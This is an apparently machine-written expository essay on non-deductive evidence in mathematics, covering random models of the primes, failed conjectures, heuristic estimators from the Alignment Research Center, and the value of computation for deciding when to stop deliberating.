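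These patterns suit an agent that follows Hacking's rule, because it may have noticed that A implies B without knowing whether either is true. An omniscient reasoner would have no use for them. Pólya thought that the rules of probability determine whether a credence should rise or fall, but not by how much, because people start from different credences. For some conjectures, mathematicians can get numbers from a model of the primes.

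### A random model of the primes

The model treats each number x as prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of all the others. It gives about 78,630 primes up to a million, and the true count is 78,498. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that, for every n, the number of primes up to n differs from the model's estimate by not much more than √n, the size of ordinary statistical error.

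Multiplying the probabilities that two numbers are prime can give a badly wrong count of prime pairs, because it treats the two events as independent. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so this method gives a chance of about 1/(ln x)² that x and x + 2 are both prime. Adding this up for every x to a million gives about 6,247 twin prime pairs. The same method gives roughly 6,247 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even.

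G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a correction in 1923. For each small prime, compare the true chance that neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by it with the chance for two unrelated numbers:

1. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time. But x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so x and x + 2 are both odd half the time. The estimate must be multiplied by 2.
2. Two unrelated numbers both avoid multiples of 3 with a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2 the chance is 1/3, because only one of the three possible remainders of x works. The factor is 3/4.
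3. For any larger prime p, the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)². This is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it gets closer and closer to 1.

The product of all these factors is about 1.3203, so the estimate is 6,247 × 1.3203, or about 8,248. There are actually 8,169 twin prime pairs up to a million, so the estimate is 79 too high, or about 1%. A random count with an average of 8,248 would typically differ from that average by about 90. Up to ten billion, the estimate is 27,411,417 and the actual count is 27,412,679. Since the estimate grows without limit, anyone who trusts the model should expect infinitely many twin primes.

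The calculation for Goldbach's conjecture is similar. An even number N can be split into a sum of two numbers in about N/2 ways, and the chance that both parts are prime is roughly 1/(ln N)². For N = 1,000,000, this predicts about 2,600 ways to write N as a sum of two primes. Many of the parts are much smaller than N and so more likely to be prime, which raises the estimate to about 3,080. The correction for divisibility multiplies this by 1.76, giving about 5,400, and the actual number is 5,402.

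The model also gives a probability that the conjecture is false. If the ways of splitting N succeed or fail independently and the expected number of successes is m, the chance of no success is about e^(−m). For even numbers above 4 × 10^18, m is more than 10^15. Summed over all these numbers, the chance of a counterexample is still below 1 in 10^(10^14).

No one should adopt that figure as a credence, because the model itself may be wrong. Its uncorrected version was badly wrong about neighboring primes. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the model also fails for some short intervals, whose length is a power of ln x. Infinitely many of these contain noticeably more or fewer primes than the model predicts. If a mathematician thinks there is one chance in a thousand that some unknown regularity invalidates the Goldbach estimate, that chance should account for most of her doubt about the conjecture.

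### Do checked cases count?

Mathematicians trust the checks of Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18 partly because the results match the random model's predictions. The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that checked cases carry no weight on their own. The tested numbers are a biased sample because almost all numbers are larger, and a number's size affects many of its properties. For example, the false claim "every number is below 10^20" holds for every number tested.

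Paseau first replies that the bias sometimes works in the conjecture's favor. A small even number can be split into two numbers in only a few ways, so Goldbach's conjecture is most likely to fail for small numbers. The same is true of Legendre's conjecture, that there is always a prime between consecutive squares. Since both conjectures hold for the small numbers checked, there is good reason to expect them to hold for larger ones. In other cases, small numbers are the easier tests. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and in 2012 Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao proved that any odd perfect number must exceed 10^1500. The absence of small examples is therefore little evidence about whether a huge one exists.

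Baker accepts that an argument from checked cases can succeed when special reasons of this sort support it. Paseau adds that such reasons are nearly always available, because mathematicians seldom have only a list of confirmed instances.

Paseau also offers a more general argument. Suppose the strength of the evidence from any finite set of confirmed cases is a number between 0 and 1, and each further case increases it. As we confirm the cases 0, 1, 2 and so on, the strength keeps rising but can't pass 1, so it approaches a limit. Nearly all the support that checking could ever provide therefore comes from a finite initial stretch of numbers, all of them "small".

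This answers a skeptic who thinks that small cases can never matter much compared with large ones. But the argument doesn't establish where the initial stretch ends, and it could end far beyond anything a computer will reach. The limit could also be 0.01. Paseau concludes that the argument affects only some versions of the skeptical view.

### Conjectures that failed late

Famous examples support Baker's worry. In 1919 Pólya himself conjectured that, for every n from 2 up, at least half the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958, and it first fails at n = 906,150,257.

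Mertens's conjecture is about the whole numbers up to n that aren't divisible by the square of a prime. It states that the counts of those with an even and an odd number of prime factors always differ by less than √n. The conjecture holds for n up to at least 10^16, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985 without giving a specific counterexample.

The third example is the random model's estimate of the number of primes up to x. The estimate is slightly too high at a million, and too high in every range that anyone has counted. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is nevertheless too low infinitely often. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, this first happens before 10^(10^(10^34)), a bound known as Skewes's number. Later calculations suggest that it first happens near 1.4 × 10^316.

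All three conjectures depend on a narrow margin. After n coin tosses, the difference between heads and tails is typically about √n, but it occasionally exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. If numbers with even and odd counts of prime factors behave like heads and tails, Mertens's conjecture should eventually fail. I. J. Good and R. F. Churchhouse made this comparison in 1968, seventeen years before the disproof, to argue that the Riemann hypothesis was plausible. Their estimate of how large the difference would become also implied that Mertens's conjecture was false.

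The coin comparison is imperfect, because with fair coins the chance that one side would keep its lead for as long as Pólya's conjecture held is only about 1 in 38,000. The number of prime factors is slightly more likely to be odd, and this bias is about as large as the random swings and usually hides them. Still, a mathematician who compared the margin with the swings would have doubted both conjectures despite all the confirmed cases. For Goldbach's conjecture, the expected number of ways to write an even number N as a sum of two primes grows almost as fast as N, while the random swings grow only about as fast as the square root of N.

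Baker's worry applies to the flaw search too. The million checks that found no flaw are weak evidence that the plan is sound if the search started with the candidates least likely to be real flaws.

### Knowledge without proof

Most mathematicians would say that nobody *knows* Goldbach's conjecture to be true, however strong the evidence. Paseau disagrees, drawing on general theories of knowledge. The oldest defines knowledge as justified true belief, and a belief in a conjecture can be true and justified without a proof. Other theories require that the belief come from a reliable process, or that the believer could not easily have been wrong, and good evidence short of proof can meet those conditions too. A few theories, such as one that requires a causal link between fact and belief, don't apply to mathematics. Paseau finds no prominent theory that allows knowledge by proof but rules out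 knowledge by other evidence.

One objection is that a lottery player with one ticket in a million doesn't know that it will lose, even though it almost certainly will. Paseau replies that the player would have exactly the same evidence if the ticket were the winner, whereas the evidence for a mathematical claim usually depends on whether the claim is true. If a number that passed primality tests were composite, for example, the test results would have been different. Paseau does not consider the overall argument decisive, and reports that the philosopher Marc Lange has proposed a condition on knowledge that only proofs would satisfy.

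James Franklin, another philosopher who defends non-deductive evidence, goes further than Paseau by holding that evidence supports a conjecture to an objective degree, just as observations support a scientific theory. If so, two mathematicians with the same evidence and different credences can't both be right. The random model comes close to giving such a degree for twin primes, but it is harder to see what the degree would be for a claim that no model covers.

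In 2009, Kenny Easwaran proposed a different reason why mathematicians insist on proof. The standard randomized primality test checks a candidate against randomly chosen numbers. Each check detects a composite number with probability at least 3/4, so the chance that a composite passes fifty checks is below 1 in 10^30. Mathematicians still don't accept the result as a proof. Easwaran argues that this is because a reader has to trust that the numbers were chosen at random, whereas a proof contains everything an expert needs to be convinced. He calls this property of proofs transferability. It matters to a community whose members build on each other's work, but much less to an agent that ran the test itself and has to act on the answer.

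Even certainty about a proved theorem rests partly on evidence other than the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis after dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. Two of those programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, but that guarantee assumes set theory. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Paseau concludes that the reasons for believing that mathematics as a whole is consistent must be non-deductive.

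### Polls and published odds

The best-documented opinions about an open problem concern whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers believe some problems in NP are not in P.

The computer scientist William Gasarch polled researchers in 2002, 2012 and 2019. The share who thought that P and NP differ rose from 61% to 83% and then to 88%. This rise doesn't necessarily show growing confidence. In the first poll, 22 of the 100 people gave no opinion and 9 thought that P equals NP, so 87% of those who chose one of the two answers already thought that P and NP differ.

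A poll also records which answer each researcher favors, not how confident they are. If every researcher had a credence of 0.6 that P and NP differ, 100% would answer that they differ. In 2019, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published probabilities of 80% for P and NP being different, 70% for the exponential time hypothesis (that a standard problem in NP needs exponential time), and 25% for a stronger version of that hypothesis. Each later claim implies the one before it, so his probabilities are consistent with the rule that a claim can't be more probable than its consequences.

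On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for calculations with addition and multiplication, are different. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P and NP since the late 1970s. Peter Bürgisser had shown in 2000 that the result would follow from a strong form of "P and NP differ", given the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof also covers. By Pólya's first pattern, proving this consequence makes the strong form more likely, so someone who gave 0.80 to the strong form and 0.95 to its consequence should now give the strong form 0.84.

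### What specialists expected in 2026

Bernhard Riemann called his hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, and most number theorists came to agree. By 2004 Xavier Gourdon had checked the first ten trillion zeros and found them all where the hypothesis puts them. But there were serious dissenters, including Littlewood, who had shown how misleading counts of primes can be and wrote in 1962 that he believed the hypothesis was false. The proof of November 2026 showed that the majority was right.

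Opinion about when a proof would arrive was much less accurate. In February, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey of the problem, outlined a possible strategy and called for further research. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that nobody had made progress on the hypothesis itself. AI then proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line on which the hypothesis places them. Aaronson judged that this weaker result already had most of the consequences for number theory. Yet Mowshowitz reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected the problem to remain unsolved until about 2035, down from the 2040s in July.

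Experts had disagreed more about the unique games conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In 2018 Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra proved a weaker version, which many researchers took as evidence for the full conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that a proof of the full conjecture was among 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026.

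The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no corners or creases. OpenAI disproved it in six papers dated 4 December 2026. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean checker accepted the central theorem, that there is an "exotic" sphere, one that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the papers also construct infinitely many.

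Analogy had been a poor guide to whether the sphere of dimension 4 has exotic versions. Spheres of dimension 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 have none, while John Milnor found some in dimension 7 in 1956. Ordinary flat space has exotic versions only in dimension 4. Topologists could use whichever comparison they found more natural, and they disagreed on the answer.

Failed attempts to refute the conjecture had also been misleading evidence. In 2009 Michael Freedman, Robert Gompf, Kim Morrison and Kevin Walker posted a plan for testing possible exotic spheres with a tool called Khovanov homology. Within days, Selman Akbulut proved that every sphere in the family they had prepared to study was ordinary. The four wrote that this made the conjecture seem more plausible, in line with Pólya's second pattern, but that their method could still work on other examples. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré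 conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that one of OpenAI's two proofs does use Khovanov homology, but through a later program that relies on objects called lasagna modules, which Morrison defined with Walker and Paul Wedrich.

### Why the record is not a clean test

Settled problems are not a random sample of open ones, so these results can mislead us about whether mathematicians are well calibrated. Suppose that experts give a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 conjectures, and that 90 of them are true, so the experts are perfectly calibrated. If false conjectures are easier to settle, because a single counterexample is enough, mathematicians might settle half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones in the next decade. Of the settled conjectures, 9 would be true and 5 false, and the experts would look overconfident. If mathematicians instead settled half of the true ones and a tenth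 of the false ones, 45 would be true and 1 false, and the experts would look too cautious.

The way conjectures become famous also distorts the record. A false claim with a small counterexample is usually refuted before anyone polls experts about it. AI companies publish the problems their systems solved, but nobody can score a list of 372 successes without the list of failures. The results also overlap. One method settled both the Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form, so the two should count as little more than one success.

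Prior opinions are hard to score too. Riemann's "very probable" could mean 0.8 or 0.99, and people remember Littlewood's doubts because they were unusual. Williams's list is better suited to a test, because he chose the claims and wrote down the probabilities before anyone knew the answers. But several of his claims imply one another, so a proof that P equals NP would make many of his estimates wrong at once.

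## Can heuristic arguments be made into a procedure?

The random model of the primes works well only for people who know when to correct it. There is no rule for which corrections are legitimate, so someone could adjust the model until it gave any answer. Formal proofs don't have this problem, because a computer can check them. Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) whether a computer could evaluate heuristic arguments too.

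### Estimates that an argument can overturn

Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a numerical estimate of the quantity. A proof checker, by contrast, gives no verdict on a statement if the supposed proof is invalid. If the quantity is 1 when a claim is true and 0 when it is false, the estimate serves as a credence in the claim. The estimator does not look for arguments itself.

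A heuristic estimator's default rule is the presumption of independence. Given estimates of P(A) and P(B), and no information about how A and B are related, it estimates P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B). It drops this assumption when an argument shows that A and B are related.

Fermat's last theorem shows how such estimates can change as corrections are added. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, counting the fourth powers and the sums of two fourth powers in each range, and treating the two properties as independent, gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking the smallest case lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Multiplying all three numbers in a solution by the same whole number gives another solution, so only solutions without a common factor should count. This lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two further corrections raise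 it to 2.2%.

For n = 3 there are no solutions, but the same method predicts about three among numbers up to a million and gives a probability of 1 that at least one exists. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0.

A later discovery can overturn a heuristic estimate, but not a valid proof. Even an estimate of 100% assumes that the events are independent, so it can be wrong if there is an unnoticed connection between them. Still, heuristic estimates can be better than expert opinion. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, whereas the heuristic predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988.

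### A circuit with shared inputs

Boolean circuits are a simpler place to test the idea. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. The question is how often a circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. Christiano and colleagues use a three-input example in which the simplest estimate is 30/64 and the true answer is 2/8. The following gates, with inputs x, y and z, give those numbers:

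1. u = x OR y, and v = y OR z.
2. s = x XOR z.
3. a = u AND s, and b = v AND s.
4. The output is a XOR b.

If the inputs to every gate are independent, u and v each equal 1 with probability 3/4, s with probability 1/2, and a and b with probability 3/8. The output is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. The estimate changes as someone points out connections:

| Connection | Calculation | Estimate |
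|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 | 47% |
| a and b share the input s, so the output is 1 only if s is 1 and u and v differ | 1/2 × (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) | 19% |
| u and v share the input y, so they differ only if y is 0 and x and z differ | 1/2 × 1/4 | 12.5% |
| x and z differ exactly when s is 1 | 1/4 | 25% |

The last estimate is exact. But a correct argument moved the estimate from 19% to 12.5%, which was further from the truth. Even an ideal estimator cannot avoid this, and someone who chooses which valid arguments to present can usually mislead it.

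With three inputs, trying all eight cases would be easier. For larger circuits, the usual method is to run the circuit on random inputs, which fails when the output is very rarely 1. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, while an argument about the circuit's structure can sometimes do it quickly.

### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation finds many connections without anyone pointing them out. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, and it is zero if they are independent. The method applies to circuits that add and multiply real numbers, with independent inputs drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It goes through the gates in order and estimates each gate's mean, its variance and its covariance with every earlier gate. For a sum, these follow exactly from the earlier values.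 For a product XY, the rules are

mean of XY = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

Cov(XY, Z) = E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z),

where E[X] is the mean of X. The rule for the mean introduces no new error, but the rule for the covariance is a guess that X, Y and Z have no three-way interaction.

For the circuit (p + q)(1 + q), where p and q are inputs, multiplying the means of the two factors gives 0 × 1 = 0. Both factors contain q, so their covariance is 1, and the method returns the correct answer, 1.

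A circuit with n gates has about n² covariances. To save time, one can supply a list of the important pairs as the "argument" and treat every other covariance as zero. This is where the method goes wrong. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and the pair X and Z is not on the list. Then the estimated average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

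6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. If X and Z both follow Y closely, they can't be unrelated. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42.

Tracking every pair would also solve this problem, but the problem returns with cumulants, which extend means and covariances to interactions among three or more quantities. In one of the paper's examples, setting an unknown sixth-order cumulant to zero leads to an estimate of about −9,000 for the average of a square. Christiano and colleagues knew of no general fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing each negative estimate with zero would discard the information behind it, and the estimates would no longer add up properly.

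### Properties that are hard to combine

The 2022 paper lists six properties that an estimator should have:

- It estimates a known constant correctly.
- It is linear, so its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs. Given a proof that a quantity is at least 0, it never returns a negative estimate.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- It ignores the order of arguments and any repetition.
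- It presumes independence until an argument shows a connection.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could state those about irrelevance and independence only informally. Cumulant propagation, which extends covariance propagation to larger groups, fails to respect proofs. An estimator that relies only on proofs can fail to be linear. Suppose it returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the proofs allow, and nobody can prove anything about two claims A and B. It gives 1/2 to each of "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither". These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the four is true. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explores linearity and respect for proofs in the simpler setting of boolean circuits.

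*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, the estimator takes each digit to be 4.5 on average, so its estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits give the exact sum, 78. Before reading the first proof, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90 on average, because if it expected a higher one, it should already have raised its current estimate.

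Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a subset of Π. The iterated estimation property is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A related property, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other estimates from the same arguments do not help it predict its error in Y.

An estimator might satisfy the equation just by recognizing any question about its own later estimate and returning its present one. The equation also gives little guidance on how to estimate simple quantities, since it always involves the estimator's own code. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external test. Over a chosen distribution of similar quantities, the estimator's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with the simpler estimates it combines.

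Linear regression can combine estimates in this way, but computing the correlations it needs can be as hard as counting the solutions of a large logic puzzle. It can also give strange results. The permanent of a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d is ad + bc, and it can be estimated from the row totals or the column totals. If all four entries are 1, both estimates are 2, which is correct, but the regression formula returns 8/3 because its weights suit tables of random positive and negative numbers. With a third estimate added, the formula gives negative answers for some tables whose entries are all positive. A more natural way of combining the three estimates avoids this but fails the test, and the researchers concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed.

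### The no-coincidence conjecture

If the nth candidate in the flaw search has an independent 1/n chance of being a real flaw, the search should eventually halt. If it ran forever, that would look like an outrageous coincidence, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that there is always a reason when something in mathematics looks like one.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and it has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,024 such inputs,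 and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have property P for an obvious reason.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that receives a circuit and a short string of advice, such that

- for every circuit with property P, some advice makes the checker accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

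If the checker had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, meaning that every instance of an NP problem with no solution would have a short proof that none exists. Allowing the checker some mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker.

If the conjecture is true, such a checker would be a step toward formalizing heuristic arguments, since the advice could describe the structure that explains the coincidence. But the conjecture does not require the advice to be an explanation, so it might be true for an uninteresting reason. The Alignment Research Center expects that if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property P by chance. If it is false, the group might give up its belief that every neural network's behavior has an explanation of this kind.

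The evidence so far is slight. Neyman reports that small circuits with property P, generated by a method a commenter suggested, had very obvious structure. Hilton points out that the principle does not cover every surprise, since among about 1,000 possibilities that each have a 1% chance, around ten should occur for no reason. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes also testing the idea on certain neural networks, because their outputs are nearly independent.

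### Tests on random networks

The Alignment Research Center wants to predict the behavior of neural networks, including harmful behavior too rare to show up in testing. In *Competing with sampling*, it adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) turned heuristic arguments into a procedure for one class of networks, wide MLPs with randomly chosen weights. An MLP is a network of layers in which each unit adds up weighted outputs from the layer before and applies a simple function to the total. They estimated each network's average output by cumulant propagation, without running the network.

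In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. The researchers also proved that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, the method needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². The proof assumes ε is small enough and each unit applies a polynomial, but the units in the main tests replaced negative totals with zero.

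The method does well here because random weights create few strong connections. The covariance of two different units shrinks as the network gets wider, so the interactions that the method leaves out matter little. Training can create strong connections, and leaving those out could produce large errors. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the step to trained networks will be much harder. One idea is to give the method advice about a trained network's structure, much as the 2022 estimator receives arguments.

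### Structure and track record

A logical inductor shown the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture would become more confident in the conjecture only after learning, from many settled claims, that such arguments predict well. An estimator should respond to the argument at once, even if it has never evaluated another such argument. Christiano and colleagues call the estimator's reasoning deductive because it works forward from a quantity's definition. Logical induction and random sampling are inductive because they infer a pattern from results.

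The two kinds of reasoning can disagree about the flaw search. Suppose again that the nth candidate has a 1/n chance of being a flaw, starting from the second. The chance that every candidate up to the millionth fails is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999,999/1,000,000,

which is one in a million. If this happens, a purely deductive estimator still gives a 1/2 chance of a flaw among the next million candidates, because nothing in the failed checks bears on the later ones. An inductive reasoner would suspect that the 1/n model was wrong.

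Christiano and colleagues agree that the record should outweigh a heuristic argument in extreme cases. If twin primes suddenly stopped appearing, they would stop betting on more, whatever the argument predicted, and look for the connection it had missed. They expect realistic reasoning to use both methods, but they study the deductive part separately because they think it is simpler and that fewer people have tried to formalize it.

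## When should an agent stop computing and act?

An agent that has settled on a credence that its plan is flawed must still decide whether to keep checking. Further computing may improve the decision, but it uses time or money. Savage raised this problem in 1967 with his bet on a digit of pi, and the economist Herbert Simon had been working on a related problem since the 1950s. Simon's theory of bounded rationality starts from the fact that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to calculate. He thought that people often "satisfice", meaning they set a target in advance and take the first option that meets it. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above $300,000.

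To use Simon's rule for when to stop looking, the seller still needs a way to choose the target. I. J. Good gave a more general rule in 1971. As Russell and Subramanian recount in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Good advised agents to maximize expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". He called this type II rationality, in contrast to type I, which excludes these costs.

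### What a computation is worth

In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for information. Two years later James Matheson and I. J. Good independently applied the same idea to thinking. As *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out, the information in this case comes from the agent's own reasoning, not from the outside world. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into rational metareasoning, a theory of how to choose computations.

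Let U(a) be the payoff of option a, and let r be the result of a computation that the agent has not yet done. The value of the computation is

E[max E(U(a) | r)] − max E(U(a)),

where E stands for an expected value and each "max" picks the best option. The first term is what the agent can expect if it computes r and then chooses, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now. Subtracting the cost of the computation gives its net value. (Many papers, such as *Learning to select computations* (2017), use "value of computation" for the net figure.) The agent should compute only if the net value is positive. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice has no value, and for a logically omniscient agent no computation has any, since it already knows every r.

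Suppose the risky plan gains 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it has a flaw, while a safe plan gains 2. Given the agent's credence of 0.30 in a flaw, the risky plan has an expected value of 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 1, so the agent would choose the safe plan. But it could first run the flaw search for another million steps, which it thinks have a 0.15 probability of finding a flaw. If they find nothing, its credence in a flaw falls to about 0.18, by the rule for updating on silent steps.

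| Result of the run | Probability | Better plan | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw | 0.15 | Safe | 2 |
| Finds nothing | 0.85 | Risky | about 4.7 |

The expected result is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 4.7, or 4.3. Without the run the agent would get 2, so the run is worth up to 2.3.

More generally, a run that finds a flaw with probability f is worth 22f − 1, or zero if that is negative. Finding a flaw saves the agent 22, because the agent gains 2 instead of losing 20. The 1 is how far the risky plan starts out behind the safe one.

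After the first million steps the agent favors the risky plan, so each further run is worth 22 times its chance of finding a flaw. Suppose running a million steps lowers the agent's utility by 1, and the chance that a flaw remains to be found halves with every million. The second million is then worth about 1.9, the third 1.1 and the fourth 0.6, so the agent should stop after the third. If the chance halves only with every tenfold increase in steps, the next nine million together are worth 1.9 but lower utility by 9, so the agent should stop after the first million.

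The flaw search suits this kind of analysis because the agent can stop it at any point and still have a usable credence. Horvitz and colleagues, in *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989), considered metareasoning especially useful for methods like this, which refine their results gradually. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same accounting to AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose reasoning, tool use and checks all take time. Some of these steps also change the outside world, so the agent can't treat them as only computation.

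### Looking one step ahead

To find the best time to stop, an agent would have to consider every sequence of computations it might perform, which is usually harder than the original decision. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed evaluating each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Their paper *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) calls this the single-step assumption and shows that it does not hold in general.

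The flaw search is one case where it fails. If the million steps are divided into ten blocks of 100,000, each block has a 0.015 chance of finding a flaw. If the first block finds nothing, the agent's credence in a flaw falls from 0.30 to 0.289, and the risky plan is worth 1.3, less than the safe plan's 2. The agent would choose the safe plan whatever the first block found, so that block has no value by itself. An agent that looks one block ahead therefore stops immediately and gives up the full run, which is worth 2.3. It takes four blocks that find nothing to bring the credence below 4/15, where the risky plan becomes better. After that, the next block is worth about 0.35.

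*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that whenever the one-step rule favors computing, so does the best policy, so the rule can err only by stopping too early. The paper also proves a partial converse, that stopping now is best if the rule would stop both now and in every situation that further computing could lead to. The flaw search doesn't meet that condition at the start, because the rule would favor continuing after four silent blocks.

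Even so, the rule worked well in the board game Othello. Suppose the best move found so far has an estimated value of α. Analyzing a different move helps only if its new estimate x turns out to be higher than α, so the expected benefit is

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α,

where p(x) is the probability density of the new estimate. The program keeps choosing the computation with the highest net value until none is positive, and then plays the best move. Russell, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), tested a version of it against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which searches to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot matter. Against an opponent that searched six moves deep, Russell's program won six games out of eight. It examined 76,371 positions and the opponent 4,640,323, about sixty times as many. Eight games say little about which program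 was stronger, but the difference in effort is hard to dismiss.

### How long the best policy computes

Hay and colleagues also found an upper limit on the average number of computations the best policy runs. If each computation reduces the payoff by c, the limit is the value of perfect information divided by c. In the flaw search, knowing in advance whether the plan has a flaw would raise the expected payoff from 2 to 7.6, a gain of 5.6. If each block of steps reduces the payoff by 0.1, the best policy therefore runs at most 56 blocks on average.

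That limit applies only to the average. In one of their examples, the first option succeeds half the time, while the second succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. Suppose that success is worth 1 and each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.005. The best policy is to keep simulating until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Two simulations cancel out with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which puts the agent back where it started. The agent needs 3.6 simulations on average, but about once in 3,300 cases it will still be undecided after twenty, and no fixed number is always enough.

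The one-step rule does worse here too. After a single simulation, one more result could at most bring the two options level, so the rule assigns no benefit to continuing. Its expected payoff, net of costs, is 0.523, compared with 0.532 for the best policy.

Go programs had been using formulas designed for gamblers facing several slot machines to choose which moves to simulate. Hay and colleagues argue that this was the wrong model, because a gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, while simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. The formulas therefore lead programs to simulate weak-looking moves too rarely, and they include no rule for when to stop simulating and play.

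An agent also has to consider all its options to rank its possible computations. Suppose option A has a value of −1.5 or 1.5 and option B has a value of 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case, while option C has a known value. If C's value is 0, checking A is worth 0.25 and checking B is worth nothing, because the agent would choose B even if its value were 0.25. If C's value is 1, checking A is still worth 0.25, but checking B is worth 0.375. The same applies to the flaw search, where a million steps without finding a flaw would not change the agent's choice if the safe plan gained 8 instead of 2.

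### Judging the program

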